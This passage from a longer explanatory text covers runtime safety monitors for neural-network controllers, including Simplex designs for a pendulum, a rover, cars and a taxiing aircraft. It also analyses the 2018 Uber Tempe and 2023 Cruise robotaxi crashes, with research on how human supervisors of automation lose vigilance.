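Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture for two real machines. In both, a single chip ran two isolated virtual computers, one for the neural network and one for the monitor and the fallback. Only the second could control the motors, so a software crash or a hacker on the neural network's side could not move the machine directly.

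One machine was a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller had to move the arm to keep the rod upright. The learned controller was a tiny network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation. The fallback was a standard controller that corrects in proportion to the error. Four numbers describe the machine's state: the angles of the arm and the rod, and how fast each is changing. The researchers calculated a region of states around the upright position from which the fallback would restore balance. The monitor used the four numbers to compute an "instability index" that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region.

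The fallback took over when the index reached 1. The network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1, which kept the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the rod drifted toward instability under the network's control, and the fallback brought it back.

The pendulum's monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, because there was too little time and computing power for a prediction. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They argue that the calculated region was a cautious underestimate, and this simpler check never caused a failure in their experiments. They also simulated states along the region's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. A full exchange with the network took up to 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.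 The monitor also checked that the network's output was fresh, so that the fallback could take over if the network was late.

The other machine was a small rover that drove down a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. Its network received three distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams, and returned a speed and a rate of turn. The researchers defined three zones by distance from an obstacle instead of calculating a recoverable region for the rover. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

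The rover stopped in time when the researchers sent it straight toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved down the corridor and the monitor repeatedly slowed it, but it finished the course. These individual demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they don't measure how often it fails.

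Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the rover's sides smaller than the one in front, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two meters wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the controller that the monitor is supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed it.

### How the monitor finds an obstacle

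The pendulum's monitor got its angles from sensors on the joints, and the rover's monitor treated anything the lidar detected below the rover's own height as an obstacle. Cars, however, usually rely on a neural network to tell obstacles from the road surface, and a monitor that uses the same network as the learned driver will miss the same obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the car's software had failed to detect, or had disregarded, an obstacle in its path.

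The monitor has a much easier task than the network. To avoid a collision, a car only needs to detect that something is there and how far away it is, without recognizing it as a pedestrian or a truck. An existing lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, can do this without machine learning.

A car's roof lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each of which hits the road a little farther away than the one below it. The algorithm calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees between one pair of points and the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

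This algorithm is simple enough for a proof. Suppose two neighboring beams hit an upright surface. The line between those two points is at 90 degrees, while the line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle is at a smaller angle α. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90 − α. At least one of these changes is 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle. Because the beams spread out with distance, the proof also gives the minimum height an object must have for guaranteed detection at each distance. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) introduced the analysis, which also covers slopes, raised objects and measurement errors, and *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapted it to air taxis.

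As the car drives, the monitor compares the obstacles from the lidar algorithm with those from the neural network. If the network has missed one that the car could hit before it is able to stop, the monitor brakes. This guarantees that the car will avoid a stationary obstacle as long as its speed is no higher than

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. Here *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the delay, and *D* is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. For a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a 0.01-second delay, and an obstacle as tall as the back of a sedan, Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph.

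That speed corresponds to a *D* of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The guarantee therefore covers city driving but not highways. With the slower braking and longer delay of the earlier example, the limit would fall to 14.8 m/s. Weather can also lower the limit. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, which would lower the simulated car's limit to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog.

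Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset of Waymo's sensor recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labeled obstacles. The researchers excluded 5,194 that were too close for the roof lidar to detect, and that a real car would need other sensors to cover. Of the rest, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two objects, which left no missed obstacles.

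If all 7,565 cases were independent, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500. But the same objects appear in frame after frame, so the evidence is weaker than that. It also does not cover rain or fog.

The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car started at different speeds and distances behind a stopped vehicle. When they hid the vehicle from the neural network, the car relying on the monitor had the same results as one that braked immediately, as long as its starting speed was below the limit. Above the limit, it crashed more often.

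Even below the limit, Perception Simplex protects only against obstacles that the network overlooks. If the network detects a deer and the car's planning software still drives into it, the monitor does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues accept this because hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives, and the monitor cannot determine whether it is. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't apply to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

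### Letting the monitor use learned information

The lidar algorithm does not detect lanes, so the monitor may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the monitor the lane boundaries the learned system detects. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle the learned system missed in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a monitor from relying on unverified learned outputs, because an error in them could disable the protection.

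Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds provided that no information flows between the borrowed function and the learned obstacle detector in either direction. In their system, lane detection meets this condition, but a processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a fault in that step could hide an obstacle from both the network and the monitor.

The guarantee applies when only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails as well, neither version of Simplex guarantees safety, but the newer one is riskier. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error by itself makes the car act dangerously, *f*₂ the chance that an overlooked obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. The table shows the risk when both faults are present, using the invented values *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5.

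| System | Chance of a dangerous action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But in the older design, a lane detection error could not switch off emergency braking for an obstacle straight ahead.

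How often both functions fail together therefore matters. The condition does not determine this because it concerns only the flow of information, and two functions that never communicate can still fail on the same difficult input, as the Knight–Leveson programs did. Lane and obstacle detection may use the same camera images, and low sun could make both fail. In the experiments, a single driving model, TransFuser++, produced both outputs. The researchers assumed that lane detection was correct and that no sensor failed, so they did not test joint failures.

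Each system ran ten times in each of two simulated situations, in clear daylight without traffic. With an overlooked obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone crashed every time, and both versions of Simplex stopped the car every time. With an overlooked obstacle close by in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex let the car finish its route in only one run of ten. Synergistic Simplex raised that to seven. Those runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

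Before braking, the monitor can also send the location of the overlooked obstacle to the learned system and let the planner try again. If the new plan passes the monitor's check, the car follows it. TransFuser++ could not accept such input, so Bansal and colleagues tested this with a different planner in another simulator. The car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes before the car entered the monitor's braking zone.

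### A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

An aircraft on the ground is an easier case, because it moves slowly, can usually stop, and has several ways to measure its position. Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network that processes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle to it. A hand-coded controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

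*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which three conventional monitors checked the aircraft's position. One used GPS, another found the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third used motion sensors. The software continually selected the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down avoids some needless stops on the runway because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

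To provoke errors, the team ran a network trained only on morning images at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Another check tested whether the camera image resembled the training data, but it could be used only to help the aircraft resume after a slowdown or halt.

The team used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses the monitor and the command, along with a proof that the software was correct. The proof does not guarantee that the GPS is accurate. The example is also slightly artificial, because the monitors' preferred source was GPS, and an aircraft with a reliable GPS position has less need of a camera network. Cofer also asks whether engineers can, in general, find monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network.

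In later work on TaxiNet, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) modeled the aircraft with a guard that stops it only after a set number of consecutive failed checks, and calculated how likely the guard was to do so. Cofer's team moved on to collision avoidance in the air. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 conference paper on the team's flight test, which used a neural network and run-time monitoring.

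The approach has also entered an industry standard for drones, ASTM F3269. Cofer says the aim is to let manufacturers update a complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified, as long as the monitors around it meet the standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, describe work on the standard's second revision. For machines that use large general-purpose AI models, Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer as the last line of defense, though their proposal is a research agenda and not a tested system.

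### Two driving systems in one production car

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two systems side by side. According to NVIDIA's announcement, an AI system does the core driving while a conventional one "adds redundancy and safety guardrails". NVIDIA calls the conventional system "safety-certified" on its product page. The AI system uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, which combines vision, language and driving actions.

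Those descriptions could fit several ways of settling a disagreement. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports from a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, that the car picks the "safest and most comfortable path", which is usually the AI's. A Simplex monitor uses a different rule. It accepts any plan from which the fallback could still recover and rejects all others, regardless of comfort. A system that scores paths for both safety and comfort might accept a little more danger for a smoother ride, unless it first excludes all unsafe paths. The word "guardrails" suggests that NVIDIA claims to exclude them, but it doesn't show that the software does.

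According to RoboHorizon, the two systems also run on one chip, and the car has no lidar. Sharing a chip can be acceptable if the designers isolate the two systems, as Nesti and colleagues did. But without lidar, the conventional system cannot use the detector from Perception Simplex, whose proof depends on the geometry of the laser beams. Where both systems rely on the same cameras, glare or darkness could mislead both. It would be useful to know how often the conventional system overrules the AI, how often it is right to do so, and how often both make the same mistake.

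### Choosing how early to intervene

How a braking monitor balances needless interventions against missed failures depends largely on what its designer assumes about the road. The 81 m stopping distance from 30 m/s assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 156 m. A monitor that still starts braking at 81 m will let the car hit the obstacle at about 21 m/s. But if the designer always assumes a wet road, the monitor will brake almost twice as early as necessary on a dry one.

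Assumptions about other drivers matter even more. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 m/s, and the rear car has the same delay and brakes as in the original example. The gap the rear car needs depends on what the car ahead might do.

| Assumption about the car ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| It could stop dead, for example in a crash | 81 m |
| It could brake at 9 m/s² | 31 m |
| It could brake at 6 m/s² | 6 m |

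A driver who keeps a two-second distance is 60 m behind, so a monitor based on the first assumption would keep braking in ordinary traffic. A monitor based on the last assumption would let the car follow at 6 m, and the car would hit the one ahead if that one braked any harder than expected. Safety can be mathematically guaranteed under each assumption, but the designer can't use the mathematics to choose between them.

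The fallback can also do harm itself. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a safe stop.

A milder first response makes false alarms less disruptive, so a designer can set the monitor to react to weaker evidence. The taxiing aircraft slowed down before it halted, and Synergistic Simplex released the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. But a milder response also needs more distance. A car moving at 30 m/s covers nearly 30 m in a second of coasting, so to allow that second before any braking, the monitor has to react at about 111 m instead of 81 m.

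## A human watching the road: the Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

Uber's engineers also had to decide how readily a car should brake, and they left the hardest emergencies to a person. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the company's test cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

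The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was traveling at about 44 mph in the right lane of a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing from the median on the left, where there was no crosswalk. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest she was impaired. But Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

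### Changing labels

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
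| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

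Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after a new label the software usually treated the walking woman as stationary. If the label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It never predicted that she would move sideways into the car's path, although the sensors had recorded her positions throughout.

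Even the right label might not have been enough for the software to predict the crossing. The software never assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross only from their measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary and partly in the lane. Three-tenths of a second later, it classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would be directly ahead, and steering around it was no longer possible.

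### A one-second wait before braking

The software then took no action for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for any emergency that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it was worried about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently.

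If the danger remained after the second was up, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. When it began, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22.3 m from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it needed a deceleration of

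$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.3} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If the car had immediately braked as hard as it could, which Tempe police determined was 9 m/s² on that road, it would just have stopped in time. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it would have hit the woman at about 17 mph instead of 39.

The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more than the limit on its strength. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left, so it would have struck her at about 35 mph even without the delay. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. These changes would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

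Predicting the pedestrian's path earlier would have helped far more. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for jaywalking. In the company's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result is weak evidence about other crashes, because Uber had revised the software with this one in mind. The company reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

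### The Volvo's own braking was switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a second system that could have intervened, Volvo's City Safety. It used radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, warned the driver of an impending collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system took control.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching it off. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed when each system would have priority.

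During the NTSB's investigation, Volvo presented a simulation of what City Safety would have done. It covered 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, all consistent with the video. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

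City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. Its advantage at that point was mostly in braking immediately, while Uber's software waited.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was designed to avoid collisions with pedestrians or reduce their severity. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, got similar results on a closed course. It drove the same model at the same speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

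This is good evidence that a separately built second system would have prevented this death or made the impact much less severe. It does not show how often City Safety would have missed the same dangers as Uber's software, or how often it would have braked needlessly during a test drive. The NTSB concluded that switching off City Safety without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

### Where the operator was looking

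The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera facing her showed that she looked down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed on its next loop. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

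The operator last looked away from the road six seconds before impact and looked back about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 m) from the woman, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. That estimate seems cautious, because the car needed about 22 m to stop from 44.8 mph at the deceleration the police had determined. This leaves 52 m, or 2.6 seconds at a steady speed, for the driver to notice her and react.

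Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. When a tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. This removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the driver's use of a phone. The driver also sometimes had to look away from the road as part of the job.

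Uber forbade operators to use their phones and could enforce the rule with the camera recordings, but supervisors rarely watched them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 operators breaking the rule and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks, its ineffective supervision of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

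### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft long before self-driving cars. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including watching the machine. But vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

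Bainbridge concluded that people cannot reliably monitor for rare faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would only teach them to distrust it.

Automation also takes away the practice a person needs to take over well. Manual operators in some plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take control has no such preparation and must act on very little information, when something is probably already wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge argued, the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should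 build the plant.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output so much that they ignore other evidence, including what they see. Both come partly from experience that seems more reassuring than it is. The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving. By the rule of three, 73 loops without a crash would show only that the risk of a crash was below about 4% per loop, but they must have felt like strong evidence that the car could manage on its own.

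The crash is an imperfect example of declining vigilance. The operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and she had put the phone in the console before she set out. The NTSB called one of her long glances deliberate, though it also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. A more conscientious operator would have done better that night, but Bainbridge argued that conscientiousness doesn't last. Even after the crash, Uber let operators spend two hours in the driver's seat before requiring a break, four times the half hour in the vigilance research.

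Bringing back the second operator may also help less than it seems. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey noted that people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort than they would alone. They also noted that extended practice did not eliminate complacency. Uber's other remedy was a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor. It would have caught this operator's long glances, but it can't detect when a driver facing the road is thinking about something else.

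### How long a takeover takes

Most takeover experiments measure how quickly a driver responds after the car asks for help, which is an easier task than monitoring. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average in 1,143 cases from four carmakers. In 520 cases from published research, the average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Response time depends on the driver's age, what the driver is doing, the traffic, the urgency and the kind of alert.

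At 44 mph, a car covers 22 m in 1.14 seconds and 54 m in 2.72 seconds. If Uber's software had alerted the operator as soon as it recognized the emergency, even a 1.14-second response would have used up nearly all the remaining distance. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The same response to an alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have left enough time to brake, but the software had not identified a danger by then.

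Researchers usually give drivers much more warning than the Tempe operator got. The simulator study *Highly automated driving* let people read a text while the car drove, then gave them eight seconds to take over. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gave drivers who were watching videos or sending messages five seconds, because earlier research had found that this was enough time to respond without encouraging people to rely too heavily on the car.

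Real cars may not warn so early. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that exceeded what their steering systems could handle. One car signaled the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver with the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds would have responded more than two seconds after the car left the lane.

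A silent failure is harder still, because the driver gets no alert and must first notice that something is wrong. Uber also expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. An operator who saw the woman would therefore have had to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself, and waiting to find out would have used up much of the 2.6 seconds.

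### Can a human supervisor be enough?

Some researchers conclude that people should not use an automated tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions, with a human merely watching it, unless the tool is significantly better than a human at the task. They start from the finding that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that training does little to prevent it. The problem arises with machines that fail too rarely to keep people alert but often enough for their inattention to do harm.

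A made-up example illustrates why the middle of the range can be the most dangerous:

| Machine's errors per 10,000 decisions | Share the human catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

In the second row, the machine is five times more reliable than in the first, but more errors get through because the human has stopped paying attention. In the third, the machine is so reliable that it no longer matters whether the human is paying attention.

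The researchers allow for two other arrangements. The first gives the machine only the parts of the task at which it is nearly perfect and leaves the human real work to do on the rest. New Zealand's public accident insurer designed its claims software this way. The software could accept a straightforward claim but never decline one, and it passed everything else to staff. The second uses a mediocre tool, which may be acceptable only when it has information that people lack and the human still makes the decision. Even then, the researchers warn, people may become complacent again as the tool improves.

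This is a practical problem for self-driving cars, because someone has to supervise the car on public roads while the developer is still collecting evidence that it is better than a human driver. Closed courses, simulation and an active backup such as City Safety reduce the dependence on that person but do not remove it.

Accident reports also give a one-sided picture of human supervision, because they describe the times it failed. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. In one of those two, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. These figures don't show how many collisions operators prevented, but the number may be substantial, because operators routinely met jaywalkers, whom the software was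 not designed to account for.

People's ability to deal with what designers did not foresee is the main argument for keeping them involved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human behavior as a liability to be controlled, even though few of their usual solutions would work without it. The Tempe software had to fit the woman into one of its categories before it could predict where she would go, whereas a person would have seen someone walking into the road.

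Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, defend human oversight but set five preconditions for it to work:

- the relevant information is available in time;
- the overseer can notice it;
- the overseer interprets it correctly;
- the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act;
- an effective intervention is still possible.

The operator in Tempe had the authority and training to brake, but Uber's design made the car harder to supervise even before she looked at her phone. The tablet displayed the route but not that the system could not consistently classify the object ahead. The software gave no alert when it began its one-second wait, and by the time it sounded one, it was too late to prevent the crash.

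Gaube and colleagues also argue that one person watching in real time is often not enough. They say others should look for patterns over many trips and change the system, and someone should enforce the rules. Uber could have done some of this by reviewing the camera recordings. Outside the company, Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission before testing cars with an operator on board.

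The two sides agree on more than it may seem. Gaube and colleagues accept that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and they warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and make the overseer a scapegoat. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better design can make a supervisor dependable enough. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped expose unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors, so the case for their conditions is plausible but still largely untested.

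### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also calls for overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias, though there is evidence that knowing about complacency does little to prevent it.

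Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from that August. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 will not govern them directly.

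Gaube and colleagues point out that it is hard to test whether oversight meets such requirements in practice. Oversight of the Tempe car would have met several of them on paper, since the car had a trained operator who could take control by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob.

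## A car that misread its own crash: Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The operator in Tempe could have braked. By 2023, Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was running taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel and nobody continuously watching each car remotely. After a collision, the car's software decided whether to stay put or move, and the car connected to remote assistants, contractors in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around it.

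On the evening of October 2, 2023, one of these cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then started again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She was severely injured.

Two investigations followed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid rides, but blacked out much of Exponent's report.

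### The sequence of the crash

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her without braking. The Nissan's driver later fled. Exponent used the Cruise car's data to reconstruct what happened next, measuring time from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
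|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time | not given |
| −0.25 | The software sends the first commands to steer and brake | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | not given |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
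| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over | rising to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop | not given |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the first impact if it had sent a brake command about half a second earlier, at 0.78 seconds. She was just landing then, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. The report also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Its claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

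The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not whether they would hit each other. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) adds that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

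### Why the software chose to pull over

Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision with an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulled over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

The software correctly detected the collision. To classify what the car had hit, it distinguished only between vehicles or other large objects and everything else, and it cautiously treated everything else as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Exponent found that losing the label "pedestrian" therefore made no difference to what the car did after the impact, whereas in Tempe the changing labels had disrupted the prediction of the woman's path.

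The software recorded the wrong impact location. To determine which side of the car had been hit, it used the tracked positions of objects just before the impact. The woman was lying on the road so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidars used for this tracking. They could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

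The car rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it started to pull over. The published report does not explain this rule, but something that hits the side of a car is presumably less likely to end up under it.

A second error then made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, where this kind of stop was supposed to end, but its digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find a better one. With an accurate map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact, and if it had located the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop regardless of the map.

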